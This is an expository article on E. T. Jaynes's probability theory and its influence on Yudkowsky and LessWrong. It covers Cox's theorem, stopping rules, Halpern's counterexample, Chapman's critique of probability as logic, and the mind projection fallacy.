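# E. T. Jaynes's influence on Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong's Bayesian thinking

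## Jaynes's book and how it reached Yudkowsky

Edwin Thompson Jaynes (1922–1998) was an American physicist who held that probability theory extends logic by giving rules for reasoning when there is too little information for a proof. He set out this view in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, a textbook he left unfinished, which Cambridge University Press published in 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, credits the book with changing how he thought about reasoning. His essays of 2006 to 2009, known as the Sequences, brought Jaynes's ideas to a general audience, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded in 2009. Three main ideas passed from the book to the forum: an imaginary reasoning robot, whose design rules lead to probability theory through Cox's theorem; the "mind projection fallacy",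 the mistake of treating one's own ignorance as a feature of the world; and maximum entropy, a rule for choosing probabilities that assume no more than one knows.

### From lecture notes to textbook

Jaynes grew up in Iowa, worked on microwaves for the US Navy, and earned his doctorate at Princeton in 1950 under the physicist Eugene Wigner, according to three colleagues' obituary in Physics Today, *Edwin Thompson Jaynes* (2000). He taught at Stanford and, from 1960, at Washington University in St. Louis. In 1957 he published two papers that treated statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with very many particles, as inference from partial information. *Physical Review* printed them against its referee's advice. Mainstream journals rejected his manuscripts so often that much of his work on probability came out in conference proceedings.

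The book began as notes for lectures that Jaynes gave at Stanford in 1956 and repeated at universities and research laboratories until 1970. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (2003) names his main influences as the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, the physicist Richard Cox, the mathematician George Pólya and the founder of information theory, Claude Shannon. He dedicated the book to Jeffreys's memory. A 446-page "fragmentary edition" appeared in 1974, according to a reader's self-described "biased review" of the finished book, also titled *Probability theory*. When Jaynes died in April 1998, most of a planned second volume on applications was missing or incomplete. His former student Larry Bretthorst edited the existing material, left out the missing chapters, and turned many of the smaller gaps into exercises.

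By then the manuscript had been online for years and had reached "cult status" there, according to *Honesty in Inference* (2004), American Scientist's review of the printed book. The free version later came down because of copyright issues with Cambridge, according to a notice on the Schneider Lab website. In a LessWrong thread, *Draft of Edwin Jaynes' "Probability Theory"*, one member recalls printing the draft and reading it several times before buying the hardcover. According to another comment, the book would not sell at all without the draft's readers. Yudkowsky probably read the draft too, since his essay *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* cites the work as "Jaynes (1996)", using the date of Jaynes's preface rather than that of the printed edition.

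Physicists received the book warmly. In a review for *Physics Today*, Baierlein (2004) reported disagreeing with only a handful of assertions in more than 600 pages, but doubted that a beginner could learn from the book. The reviewer in *American Scientist* thought its polemics were somewhat less relevant because the Bayesians had already won.

### Bayes's theorem and the two schools

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis H once some data D have come in:

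P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

The bar means "given". P(H) is the prior, the probability assigned to the hypothesis before seeing the data. P(D | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky's own introduction to the theorem uses breast-cancer screening. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those 100 get a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also test positive. So 1,030 women test positive and 80 of them have cancer, which means a woman with a positive result has an 80/1,030, or 7.8%, probability of having cancer. The test is fairly good, but the probability is low because the prior is only 1%.

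Frequentists and Bayesians both accept Bayes's theorem but disagree about what it can be applied to. Frequentists define a probability as a long-run frequency, such as the share of heads in an endless series of coin tosses. On that definition "this drug works" has no probability, because the drug either works or doesn't, and a statistician can only ask how often a given method would lead to error over repeated use. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so any hypothesis can have one, but they need a prior, which frequentists criticize as subjective. Jaynes was a Bayesian who went further than many others. He held that the rules of probability are the only consistent rules for inference of any kind, and that frequentist techniques are ad hoc devices, each usable only in the small domain it was invented for. He conceded that Bayesian methods can't start until a problem is well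 developed, with a model and a list of hypotheses.

### What Yudkowsky says he took from it

Yudkowsky tells the story in two essays of 2008. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he begins with a puzzle. A mathematician mentions that she has two children and that one or more of them is a boy. How likely is it that both are boys? A common answer is 1/3, because three equally likely families contain a boy (boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy) and one of them has two. Yudkowsky objected that a mother of one boy and one girl might just as well have mentioned the girl. If she picks at random, mixed families produce the remark about a boy only half the time, and the answer rises to 1/2. Someone told him that this was the Bayesian answer and that "orthodox" statistics gave 1/3. He was astonished that any other kind of statistics existed. (The anecdote is a little hard on frequentists, who are free to model how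 the speaker chose her words.)

At the time, Yudkowsky writes, he thought of Bayes's theorem as a neat tool, one of many techniques for building artificial intelligence. The enlightenment of the title came with Jaynes's book, which presented probability theory as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". Someone might have to approximate these rules for lack of computing power but could never improve on them. Yudkowsky was struck by how Jaynes solved a problem in several ways, got the same answer each time, and then found the illegitimate step in other people's conflicting answers. He decided to hold his own work to that standard. Before accepting an AI design that seemed like a good idea, he would have to understand why it could not be done any other way. None of his existing theories came close to meeting it, so he threw them out and began studying probability and decision theory.

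*The Level Above Mine* gives the same account in more personal terms. Yudkowsky lent the book to a friend, who said Jaynes was like a thousand-year-old vampire. In fantasy fiction, vampires grow more powerful with age. Yudkowsky agreed, and admitted that he had not mastered any subject as Jaynes had mastered probability. He writes that giving up his "precious theories" because they did not meet Jaynes's standard was a real and difficult step.

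Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory some years after the events, and he warns in the same essay that his memory for such things is poor. He is unsure whether he read Jaynes before or after he recognized how badly his earlier thinking about AI had gone wrong, so the book may have prompted that change of mind or only shaped it. He also credits the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used Bayes's theorem as the standard of correct reasoning in their research on systematic errors in human judgment. Another influence he names is the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose book on probabilistic reasoning showed him how much time a precise theory can save.

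### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky's fullest statement of what he learned from Jaynes is *Beautiful Probability*, posted in January 2008. It compares exact Bayesian calculation to a Carnot engine, an ideal heat engine whose efficiency no engine running between the same two temperatures can exceed. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but thermodynamics still limits every real engine and explains its losses. Similarly, the exact Bayesian answer often takes too much computation to find, but Yudkowsky thinks any method that works does so to the extent that it approximates that answer. Ordinary linear regression, for instance, gives the best single estimate for someone who assumes bell-shaped errors and a flat prior over the parameters.

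His test case comes from Jaynes's *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990). Two medical researchers try the same treatment in different hospitals. One decided beforehand to stop after 100 patients, while the other, a zealot for the treatment, decided to continue until the data showed a cure rate definitely above 60%. Both end up with 70 cures in 100 patients. Should we draw different conclusions from the two trials?

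A standard frequentist analysis may well do so, because it calculates how often a result at least this impressive would occur if the treatment were no better than some baseline, and that depends on what else could have happened. If the sample is fixed at 100 patients and the true cure rate is 60%, at least 70 patients would be cured about 2.5% of the time, which is below the usual 5% threshold for significance. For the zealot, the calculation must include all the other points at which he might have stopped, so the same data may not be significant.

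The Bayesian calculation uses only the likelihood. Let θ be the true cure rate. Any particular sequence of 70 cures and 30 failures has probability θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰. Under the fixed plan, the chance of ending with 70 cures is this quantity times the number of possible orderings, about 2.9 × 10²⁵. Under the zealot's plan some orderings drop out, because he would have stopped earlier, so the multiplier is a smaller number. But neither multiplier depends on θ. The two likelihoods are proportional, and when we compare one cure rate with another the multiplier cancels. For 0.7 against 0.5, both trials give

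(0.7/0.5)⁷⁰ × (0.3/0.5)³⁰ ≈ 3,745

or roughly 3,700 to 1 in favor of 0.7. Someone who began by thinking 0.5 a hundred times more probable than 0.7 should end up favoring 0.7 by about 37 to 1, whichever hospital the data came from.

The figure needs care because 0.7 is the cure rate that best fits the data. If the prior is instead spread evenly across all cure rates from 0 to 1, the data favor that hypothesis over a rate of 0.5 by about 430 to 1. They favor 0.7 over 0.6, the rate the zealot wanted to beat, by less than 9 to 1. The stopping plan doesn't change any of these ratios.

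Jaynes thought it absurd that a conclusion should depend on an experimenter's private thoughts. If a dozen physicists agreed to end a joint experiment at the same point, each for a different private reason, the orthodox view would, he argued, require them to publish a dozen different conclusions from one set of data. He also denied that a zealot could do much harm. The 70 cures suggest a true rate of 70%, give or take 5 points. If the real rate were 50%, an honest experimenter would almost certainly never produce such data, even by sampling for billions of years.

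The arithmetic supports his claim. If the true rate is 0.5, each cure multiplies the likelihood ratio of 0.7 to 0.5 by 1.4 and each failure multiplies it by 0.6, and the average of the two is 1. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 3,745 chance of ever reaching $3,745, whatever his rule for quitting.

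### The frequentist objection

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has argued the opposing side for years. Suppose a researcher tests whether an average is zero and keeps sampling until the result is significant at the 5% level. With a fixed sample size, the test would wrongly reject a true average of zero 5% of the time. Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, points out that this stopping rule makes the error rate higher. Five evenly spaced looks at the data already raise it to about 14%, and a researcher who can keep sampling indefinitely is certain to get a "significant" result eventually. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on Mayo's blog, dismisses the talk of private intentions as a distraction and says that a stopping rule makes "real alterations to the probative capacity of the test". Physicists make a similar correction when they search a wide range of energies for a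 bump that might be a new particle.

Jaynes and Mayo are both right about their own examples. A result that only just reaches the 5% level favors even the best-fitting alternative over zero by less than 7 to 1. A researcher who could keep collecting data indefinitely could reach any stricter level and make that ratio as high as they liked, but only by choosing the alternative after seeing the data. If the alternative is fixed in advance, the gambler's limit applies, so when the average really is zero, the chance of ever reaching a ratio of 100 to 1 against zero is at most 1 in 100. A Bayesian sets the prior over the alternatives before seeing the data, and so will seldom be badly misled if that prior reflects what he or she actually believes. This protection can fail when priors are chosen by convention or convenience, as in much applied work.

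Bayesians accept this consequence. A post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *Stopping rules and Bayesian analysis* (2018), explains why, from a Bayesian standpoint, it is not cheating to run an experiment until it reaches significance and then stop. The preprint *Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* gives the example of a detective, who never discounts a clue because of how he planned to end the investigation. The example is a fair description of how people learn, but it does not address the concerns of a journal editor or a drug regulator, who must judge thousands of reports and has good reason to care how often a procedure misleads. Mayo (2025) agrees that much of the conflict between the schools is about whether a method's error rates should count once the data are in.

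Several readers of *Beautiful Probability* raised the more practical worry that if the zealot publishes only when he succeeds, we never hear from the zealots who failed. The reply in the comments was that selective reporting does change the likelihood, because it changes the probability that we would see these data under each hypothesis. The same reasoning gave 1/2 in the puzzle about the two children. Jaynes's example assumes that both researchers would report honestly whatever happened, which is not always true in real trials.

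### The book's standing on LessWrong

Even Yudkowsky's readers did not all accept the argument. When members reread the Sequences together in 2011, they had the same dispute in the thread *[SEQ RERUN] Beautiful Probability*. One participant was annoyed that nobody had simulated the two trials, and another answered that a proof needs no simulation.

LessWrong has a page for the book, *ET Jaynes*, which collects 21 posts. They include walkthroughs of the text, questions about whether Cox's theorem withstands criticism, and a post encouraging hesitant readers, titled "Don't be afraid of the thousand-year-old vampire". One member guessed that fewer than 5% of members had read substantial portions of the book, noting that most people in the reading groups gave up and that hardly anyone quoted it. But when he searched the site, he found far more mentions of the name Jaynes than of any other statistician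 he tried.

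## The reasoning robot and Cox's theorem

Jaynes introduces his robot in the first chapter of his book. The chapter opens with a policeman who hears a burglar alarm at night and sees a masked man climb out of a jewelry store's broken window with a bag of jewelry. The policeman immediately concludes that the man is dishonest. He hasn't proved it, since the man might own the store and be rescuing his stock on the way home from a masquerade party after a passing truck threw a stone through the glass. Still, the conclusion is clearly reasonable, and Jaynes wanted to know what rules make it so. To avoid arguments about how human brains work, he asked how to build a robot that reasons well from incomplete information. Readers who dislike how it reasons are free to reject it and design another.

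### From three requirements to two rules

Jaynes asks three things of the robot:

1. It represents the plausibility of a statement by a real number, and a larger number means more plausible.
2. Its reasoning agrees with common sense in direction. If new information makes A more plausible and doesn't change how plausible B would be given A, then "A and B" can't become less plausible. A tiny change in one plausibility also can't cause a jump in another.
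3. It is consistent. Different ways of working out an answer lead to the same result, the robot ignores no relevant evidence, and it assigns the same plausibilities whenever it knows the same things.

The derivation that follows is largely Richard Cox's, from 1946. Write A | C for the plausibility of A given C. To judge "A and B", the robot can first judge B, and then judge A on the assumption that B is true. So Jaynes looks for a function F that combines the two numbers:

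(A and B | C) = F(B | C, A | B and C)

Knowing how plausible A and B are separately would not be enough to determine how plausible they are together. A stranger could quite plausibly have a blue left eye or a brown right eye, but is unlikely to have both. In *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), a draft of the book's second chapter, Jaynes cites an analysis by Myron Tribus of all eleven possible sets of inputs. Only this one and the same set with A and B exchanged never conflict with common sense.

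With three statements there are two ways to proceed, since the robot can combine the first two and then add the third, or combine the last two first. Consistency requires the same answer:

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Multiplication satisfies this equation. So does addition, but a robot that adds is only storing the logarithms of numbers that another robot would multiply. Cox showed that if F is smooth and increasing, every solution is multiplication on some scale. In other words, some function w turns the robot's plausibilities into numbers that obey the product rule:

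w(A and B | C) = w(B | C) × w(A | B and C)

On this scale certainty is 1 and, by convention, impossibility is 0.

Negation comes next. The plausibility of "not A" must depend on that of A through some decreasing function S. Because the product rule applies to "A and not B" as well as to "A and B", S has to satisfy a second equation, x S(S(y)/x) = y S(S(x)/y). Its solutions are S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m), where m is any positive number. Setting p = wᵐ removes m and leaves the sum rule:

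p(A | C) + p(not A | C) = 1

These are the ordinary rules of probability. Bayes's theorem follows in one line from the product rule, which gives two expressions for p(A and B | C), one starting from A and one from B. "And" and "not" are enough to build every other combination of statements, so the robot needs no further rules for combining plausibilities. It still needs starting probabilities, which the two rules do not supply.

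### Which assumptions do the work

The requirement that F be strictly increasing is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot gave "A and B" the smaller of its two input numbers. This rule passes the consistency test for three statements, but raising the larger input doesn't change the result. Jaynes excludes it because making either input more plausible should make "A and B" more plausible, unless the other is impossible. He also assumes that F has a derivative, to keep the proof short. The mathematician János Aczél proved the result without that assumption, in eleven pages.

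The result depends even more on the first requirement, that degrees of plausibility be represented by real numbers. Jaynes says this is practically forced on us, since a machine has to store a plausibility as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. This is a weak reason, because a machine can store two voltages as easily as one. Jaynes is more careful in the book's preface, where he says that the rules are unique *if* real numbers represent degrees of plausibility.

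LessWrong writers often state the conclusion without the "if". *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, a 2017 post by Kevin Van Horn, gives the name "strong Bayesianism" to the view that probability theory is the only workable extension of logic to degrees of certainty. On this view, frequentist methods suit only a narrow class of questions, those about repeated events. Most researchers want to know what they may conclude and how confidently, and Cox's theorem is supposed to show that only Bayesian methods answer that.

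Yudkowsky also relies on an argument that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. They argued that people whose beliefs break the rules of probability will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely. He should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. He has then spent $1.20 to collect exactly $1. A slightly longer series of bets guarantees a loss for anyone who breaks the product rule. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky extends this reasoning from bets to decisions in general.

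The betting argument doesn't need smooth functions, but it also assumes that a single number measures each belief. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is somewhere between 30% and 80% can buy the rain ticket only below 30 cents and sell it only above 80. Nobody can trap this person into a sure loss, but they have to turn down many bets, some of them good.

### Halpern's counterexample

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, found a gap in the usual proofs. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), he points out that consistency requires the equation for F to hold only for values of x, y and z that occur together, one after another, in a chain of judgments, but the proofs need it to hold for all values. If the robot is considering a finite number of possible outcomes, only finitely many such combinations occur.

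Halpern's example has twelve outcomes in four groups of three. Each outcome has a weight, and the robot's plausibilities are ordinary probabilities proportional to the weights, with one exception. When all three outcomes in the last group are still possible, he shifts a tiny amount δ from the first to the second. The table leaves out the large factors that keep the groups from interfering with one another.

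| Group | Weights | What F must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | F(5/11, 3/5) = 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | F(11/19, 5/11) = 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | F(11/19, 3/11) = 3/19 |
| 4 | 3 − δ, 2 + δ, 14 | F(5/19, 3/5) = (3 − δ)/19 |

In group 1, for instance, the first two outcomes together have plausibility 5/11, and the first alone has plausibility 3/5 given those two and 3/11 overall. F can combine 11/19, 5/11 and 3/5 in two orders. Starting with the first pair gives 5/19 and then (3 − δ)/19, while starting with the last pair gives 3/11 and then 3/19. The equation fails, and no change of scale can turn this robot's numbers into probabilities. Yet the robot never contradicts itself, because those three values never occur in a single chain among the twelve outcomes. Its F is smooth and strictly increasing, and its rule for negation is the usual 1 − x.

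The damage is limited, because Halpern's robot differs from a Bayesian one only by δ, and he suspects that every such exception is close to some system of probabilities. Asked what his result means for the use of probability, he answers "Not much", since there are many other justifications for it. He also describes two repairs. One adds an endless supply of imaginary coin tosses to the problem, so that every combination of values nearly occurs. The other requires the robot to use the same F and S for every problem it might face. In a follow-up, *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern says that all the known repairs need rather strong assumptions. He also withdraws his criticism that Cox had missed an assumption, because Cox had stated it.

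The second repair suits Jaynes well. He wanted rules for reasoning about anything, and it would be odd for his robot to combine plausibilities by one rule when reasoning about dice and another when reasoning about burglars. But the repair adds a requirement to his list and rules out a robot whose beliefs come in only a fixed number of grades, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, avoids the gap by starting from four different requirements. The first three are that a statement's plausibility does not change when something is restated in logically equivalent words, when a new name is introduced, or when irrelevant information is added. The fourth is that if A implies B but B does not imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B. He does not assume that plausibilities are numbers, or even that the robot can always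 rank two statements by plausibility. From the four requirements he proves that plausibilities must behave like probabilities, and he also derives their values. The probability of A given X is the number of true/false combinations that make both A and X true, divided by the number that make X true. If the robot knows only "a or b", three combinations remain and a is true in two of them, so a has probability 2/3.

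A drawback of the theorem is that counting every combination equally prevents the robot from learning from examples. If the robot knows only that nine ravens are black, half of the remaining combinations make the tenth raven black, so the probability is still 1/2, as it was before anyone saw a raven. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered and rejected this way of assigning probabilities. Van Horn requires the robot to add whatever it knows about how ravens resemble one another to X as further statements. He leaves open whether all background knowledge can take that form. A reader of his LessWrong post raised a related worry, that the fourth requirement gives every logically possible world a probability above zero. Van Horn replied by asking what basis anyone could have for ruling out a world that the available information allows.

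### Which logic does probability extend?

David Chapman, a writer with a doctorate in artificial intelligence from MIT, accepts that probability extends a kind of logic but thinks Jaynes was confused about which kind. His essay *Probability theory does not extend logic* is based on the difference between propositional and predicate logic. Propositional logic, the only kind Cox's theorem covers, joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not" but ignores what is inside them. It therefore can't derive "Socrates is mortal" from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man", because it treats the three statements as unrelated. Predicate logic can, because it adds objects, relations between them, and the phrases "for all" and "there exists".

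Chapman's main example is the claim that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Stating it in formal logic takes three uses of "for all" and "there exists", one inside another. Suppose DNA tests make it 99% probable that Arthur is the father of an animal called Edward, 99% probable that Harold is, and only 1% probable that Arthur and Harold are the same animal. Chapman says that working out how this should change our confidence in the general claim requires reasoning from particular cases to a generalization, which is outside the scope of probability theory.

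In this case, though, probability gives a fairly sharp answer. The general claim is false if Arthur is Edward's father, Harold is Edward's father, and Arthur and Harold are different animals. Each of these three conditions fails with probability 1%, so all three hold with probability at least 97%, and the general claim can be at most 3% probable. Logic was needed to see that the conditions contradict the claim, and probability then gave the 3% limit. Chapman could fairly reply that this is his point. He thinks people who combine the two often don't notice how much they rely on logic.

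Jaynes anticipated the objection and dismissed it. In a passage headed "Nitpicking", he says that the symbols of predicate logic are only abbreviations for short phrases, and that plain English works better. Chapman calls this "defiantly obstinate confusion". The blog post *Probability Does Extend Logic* defends Jaynes and argues that Chapman's examples are mostly complaints about notation and the ambiguity of English. But Van Horn (2017), in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, accepts Chapman's central claim, saying he had thought it too obvious to mention, and adds that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic. He disputes only how much the claim matters. In his view, people use predicate logic to build a model of a situation, then use probability to reason within the model.

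This division of labor works well for finite problems. One LessWrong commenter imagined ten ravens and ten crows, each black or white. That makes 2²⁰, or about a million, possible worlds, and "all the ravens are black" is ten statements joined by "and", one for each raven. With infinitely many ravens, the list would never end. A harder problem is that Jaynes and Van Horn both require the robot to give logically equivalent statements the same plausibility. Given enough time, a machine can always check whether two statements in propositional logic are equivalent, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no machine can do this for every pair of statements in predicate logic. No one could therefore build a robot that met the requirement in predicate logic, however fast its computer.

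### Can one number hold a belief?

Jaynes admits that a single number leaves out most of what people feel about a statement. People react to "Your mother-in-law just wrecked your new car" with more than a judgment of its plausibility, but he sets those other reactions aside. Yet one number doesn't seem to fully describe even plausibility. I may give a 50% probability both to a tossed penny landing heads and to there once having been life on Mars. A thousand more tosses would hardly change my estimate for the penny, while one fossil would settle the question about Mars.

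Chapman made the point in a 2013 LessWrong post on meta-probability, using gambling machines that each take a $1 coin and return either $2 or nothing. One machine, a brown box, pays out 45% of the time. Two others are green boxes that look the same, but one pays out 90% of the time and the other never does. You draw a box at random and receive 100 coins. If the box is brown, it is better to keep your money, because each coin returns 90 cents on average. If it is green, the probability that the first coin pays out is also 45%, but now it is better to play. You put in one coin and stop if it loses. If it wins, you have the good box, and each of the other 99 coins earns 80 cents on average. This plan leaves you about $35 ahead on average.

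Jaynes had his own way of describing the difference, and Chapman borrowed it. For each number p between 0 and 1, Jaynes defines a statement Aₚ with the property that anyone who knows Aₚ should give A the probability p, whatever else they know. The robot then spreads its belief over the different values of p, and its probability for A is the average:

P(A) = ∫ p · g(p) dp

where g(p) is the density of belief at p. For the brown box all the belief sits at 0.45. For a green box half of it sits at 0 and half at 0.9. The average is the same, but a single win moves the second robot from 0.45 to 0.9 and leaves the first where it was.

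The boxes therefore don't refute the robot, because it assigns a separate number to each of a great many statements. The probability that the first two coins both pay out is about 20% for the brown box and 40.5% for a green one, so the robot's ordinary probabilities already include the difference. Chapman himself said that standard decision theory could handle this case. His doubts are about cases where nobody has opened the boxes and counted the ways they can pay out. He thinks the Aₚ method covers only the simplest problems, and that people often have no idea what number to give. Van Horn's theorem is a partial answer. Someone who says "anywhere from 0 to 1" about every open question gives "A and B" the same rating as A, which violates the fourth requirement.

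### From the robot to people

Even if the theorem is sound and the robot is ideal, it is unclear what a person should do about it. Chapman regards the choice between probability and other methods as an engineering question, settled by what works. He adds that, as far as he can tell, the rivals to probability have had little practical success. Yudkowsky answered this way of thinking in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018), arguing that a law, unlike a tool that suits only some jobs, describes the best possible answer whether or not anyone can calculate it. As with his comparison to the Carnot engine, it does not follow that people should go around multiplying probabilities.

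A law of this kind is useful for catching mistakes. Someone who gives rain and no rain 60% each has made one, and so has someone who thinks "A and B" is more likely than A. The law helps much less with finding the right hypotheses. Chapman argues that formal methods become useful only once someone has a model, and that they don't explain where models come from. Jaynes conceded that Bayesian methods need a model to start from, and added that some scientific problems never reach that point.

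The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection on LessWrong in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). Bayesians assign probabilities to statements that are either true or false, but most of what people believe is vague or only approximately true. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, is strictly false, so its probability should be close to zero, yet engineers rightly trust it to send spacecraft to other planets. A Bayesian can reply that the engineers really believe something narrower, such as that Newton's equations will predict the spacecraft's position to within a few kilometers. This reply works well for spacecraft, where people know how to state the narrower claim, but less well for beliefs such as "she is a good manager".

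Jaynes made the same distinction. He allowed the robot to consider whether Beethoven and Berlioz ever met, but not whether Beethoven's music has "a better sustained quality" than Berlioz's, although he believed it did. He suggested that the Aₚ distribution might one day let the robot help with such questions. It is hard to see how, because the distribution describes how far an opinion would move with more evidence, and no new evidence about Berlioz would settle what "better sustained" means.

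## The mind projection fallacy

Jaynes's robot assigns probabilities that describe what it knows, so a robot with different information would assign different probabilities to the same event. Jaynes thought scientists constantly forget this and treat facts about their own minds as facts about nature. He named the mistake after the film projector, which makes marks on a strip of film look like real objects moving across a screen.

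In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes describes two forms of the mind projection fallacy. In the first, people may mistake something they imagined for a real property of the world. His oldest example is belief in gods who control the weather and the sea, and a modern one is statisticians' habit of testing whether data are "random", as if randomness were a property like mass. In the second, people may mistake their own ignorance for indeterminacy in nature, and conclude that an event has no cause because they don't know of one.

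Jaynes had felt uneasy about such reasoning for 40 years before he saw what was wrong with it. As an undergraduate, he learned the statistics of identical particles from the argument that the particles behave differently because we can't tell them apart. A few years later, he heard J. Robert Oppenheimer teach the same argument at Berkeley. He didn't recognize the error common to such arguments until late 1987, and he thought it had taken him so long because the error had no name.

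Jaynes's remedy was to distinguish what exists, such as a measurable frequency, from what someone knows about it. A probability describes only that knowledge. On this view, a wrong prediction is no embarrassment, because it reveals that some unknown factor is affecting the result.

### Sugar in water

In *Clearing Up Mysteries*, a talk he gave in Cambridge in 1988, Jaynes applies the distinction to sugar dissolving in water. The solution is so dilute that each sugar molecule meets only water, which is as likely to knock it left as right. The best guess about its future position is therefore where it is now. The laws of motion work equally well backward in time, so the best guess about its past position seems to be the same. That makes its average velocity zero, yet sugar spreads to where it is less concentrated.

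The guess about the past is wrong. If three neighboring cells hold 300, 200 and 100 molecules, and each molecule hops one cell left or right with equal probability, the middle cell receives on average 150 molecules from the left and 50 from the right. A molecule now in that cell therefore came from the left with probability 3/4, although its next hop is equally likely to go either way.

Jaynes does the same with Bayes's theorem. Let n be the concentration of sugar and σ² the average squared distance that a molecule moves in a time τ. For a molecule now at x, the most probable position a time τ ago is not x but

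x + σ² × d(log n)/dx

The molecule's expected position a time τ from now is x, so dividing the difference between the two positions by 2τ gives its average velocity. Multiplying that by n gives the flow of sugar:

J = −(σ²/2τ) × dn/dx

This is the standard law of diffusion, with the same coefficient that Einstein derived less directly. The flow appears in the calculation once we include what we know about where the sugar was, even though nothing pushes the molecules toward the weaker solution.

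Jaynes thought that people who regard probabilities as physically real would object to this step. But n is an actual count of molecules, so a frequentist could do the calculation too. The example better supports a narrower claim, that a probability can be correct without describing a cause. The molecule's current position is evidence of where it was earlier, even though it didn't cause the molecule to be there.

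### Coins and cards

Yudkowsky presents the idea to general readers in *Probability is in the Mind*. In his example, someone tells you that a coin is biased, but not which way or how strongly. You flip it and cover it with your hand. Yudkowsky's frequentist denies that the probability of heads is 1/2, because that would mean the coin lands heads half the time in the long run, and a biased coin doesn't. His Bayesian says the probability is 1/2, because the coin has already landed and the number can only describe what you know about it.

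Yudkowsky then imagines an automatic coin flipper that produces heads half the time, and a robot with eyesight good enough to predict each flip with 90% accuracy. He denies that the next flip has any "real" probability. You and the robot assign it different probabilities because you have different information.

Some readers objected that a competent frequentist also answers 1/2. Suppose a bag holds 100 coins, each stamped with a different percentage chance of landing heads, from 0 to 100 with 50 left out. You draw one without looking at the stamp and flip it. A frequentist can imagine repeating both the draw and the flip 10,000 times. Each coin would be drawn about 100 times, and about 5,000 of the flips would land heads. The two schools also agree that if the first flip lands heads, the probability that a second flip of the same coin will too is about 67%, because the first result makes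 it more likely that you drew a coin that favors heads.

Yudkowsky's puzzle has no bag, however. To get 1/2 the frequentist must suppose that some process supplies the coins and favors neither side, and a Bayesian will call that a prior. Yudkowsky's frequentist gives the right answer to a different question, how often this particular coin would land heads. (The "inherent propensity" that Yudkowsky has him speak of is closer to Karl Popper's theory of probability, which Jaynes also rejected, than to ordinary frequentism.)

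The essay's card puzzle is harder. I shuffle the ace of spades, the ace of hearts, the two of spades and the two of hearts, and draw two cards. One of the six equally likely hands is a pair of aces. You ask me one question, and I truthfully answer yes.

| Your question | Probability of a "yes" | Hands left | Probability of two aces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have at least one ace? | 5/6 | 5 | 1/5 |
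| Do you have the ace of spades? | 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 |
| Do you have the ace of hearts? | 1/2 | 3 | 1/3 |

If I tell you that I have at least one ace, the probability of a pair is 1/5, but if I tell you that I have the ace of spades, or that I have the ace of hearts, it is 1/3. The probabilities differ because these answers rule out different hands, and so leave you knowing different things. This can look contradictory, since any hand with an ace must contain one of those two, but Yudkowsky answers that it seems paradoxical only to someone who thinks the probability belongs to the cards.

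You can see the mistake by asking one question after the other. After I say I hold at least one ace, you ask whether I hold the ace of spades. I will say yes with probability 3/5, which raises the probability of a pair to 1/3, or no with probability 2/5, which rules out a pair. The average is 3/5 × 1/3 = 1/5. The paradoxical argument leaves out the "no" case. How you learn the suit matters too, as it did with the mother who mentioned a boy. If I name the suit of an ace I hold, choosing at random when I have both, hearing "spades" leaves the probability at 1/5.

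A frequentist who dealt thousands of hands would find all the same numbers. The puzzle is a good way to correct the belief that a hand of cards has a probability regardless of what anyone has learned about it, but it does not favor either school.

### Beyond probability

In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the idea to old magazine covers on which a monster from space carries off a woman in a torn dress. An alien with a different evolutionary history would be very unlikely to find her attractive. He suspects the artists never considered whether it would, because the brain seems to store attractiveness as a property of the woman, like her height, when it depends on who is looking. He finds the same mistake in disputes over the real meaning of "sound", in Immanuel Kant's view that space is flat by its nature, and in David Hume's belief that some ideas can be discovered by thought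 alone, without depending on anything that exists.

Jaynes had already said that the error turns up wherever people try to think. Yudkowsky adds a guess about its psychology to explain why projected properties feel so real. The philosophers he accuses of the error are less convincing examples. Kant thought space belonged to the way people perceive things, not to things in themselves, and Hume himself described the mind's tendency to spread itself onto external objects. The idea also provides no test for which properties are projections. People agree that mass is real and that attractiveness depends on the observer, but naming the fallacy will not persuade people who think chance is real that it isn't.

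### One correct prior, or many

Bayesians who agree that probabilities are in the mind disagree about how freely people can choose them. Subjective Bayesians require only that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability and change by Bayes's theorem. Objective Bayesians think that a person's information also fixes the starting probabilities. Jaynes was an objective Bayesian, and held people to the same standard of consistency as his robot. He recommended always writing P(A | I), where I is the prior information, and never just P(A). This habit prevents false paradoxes, like the one with the aces, that arise when people switch from one state of information to another without noticing.

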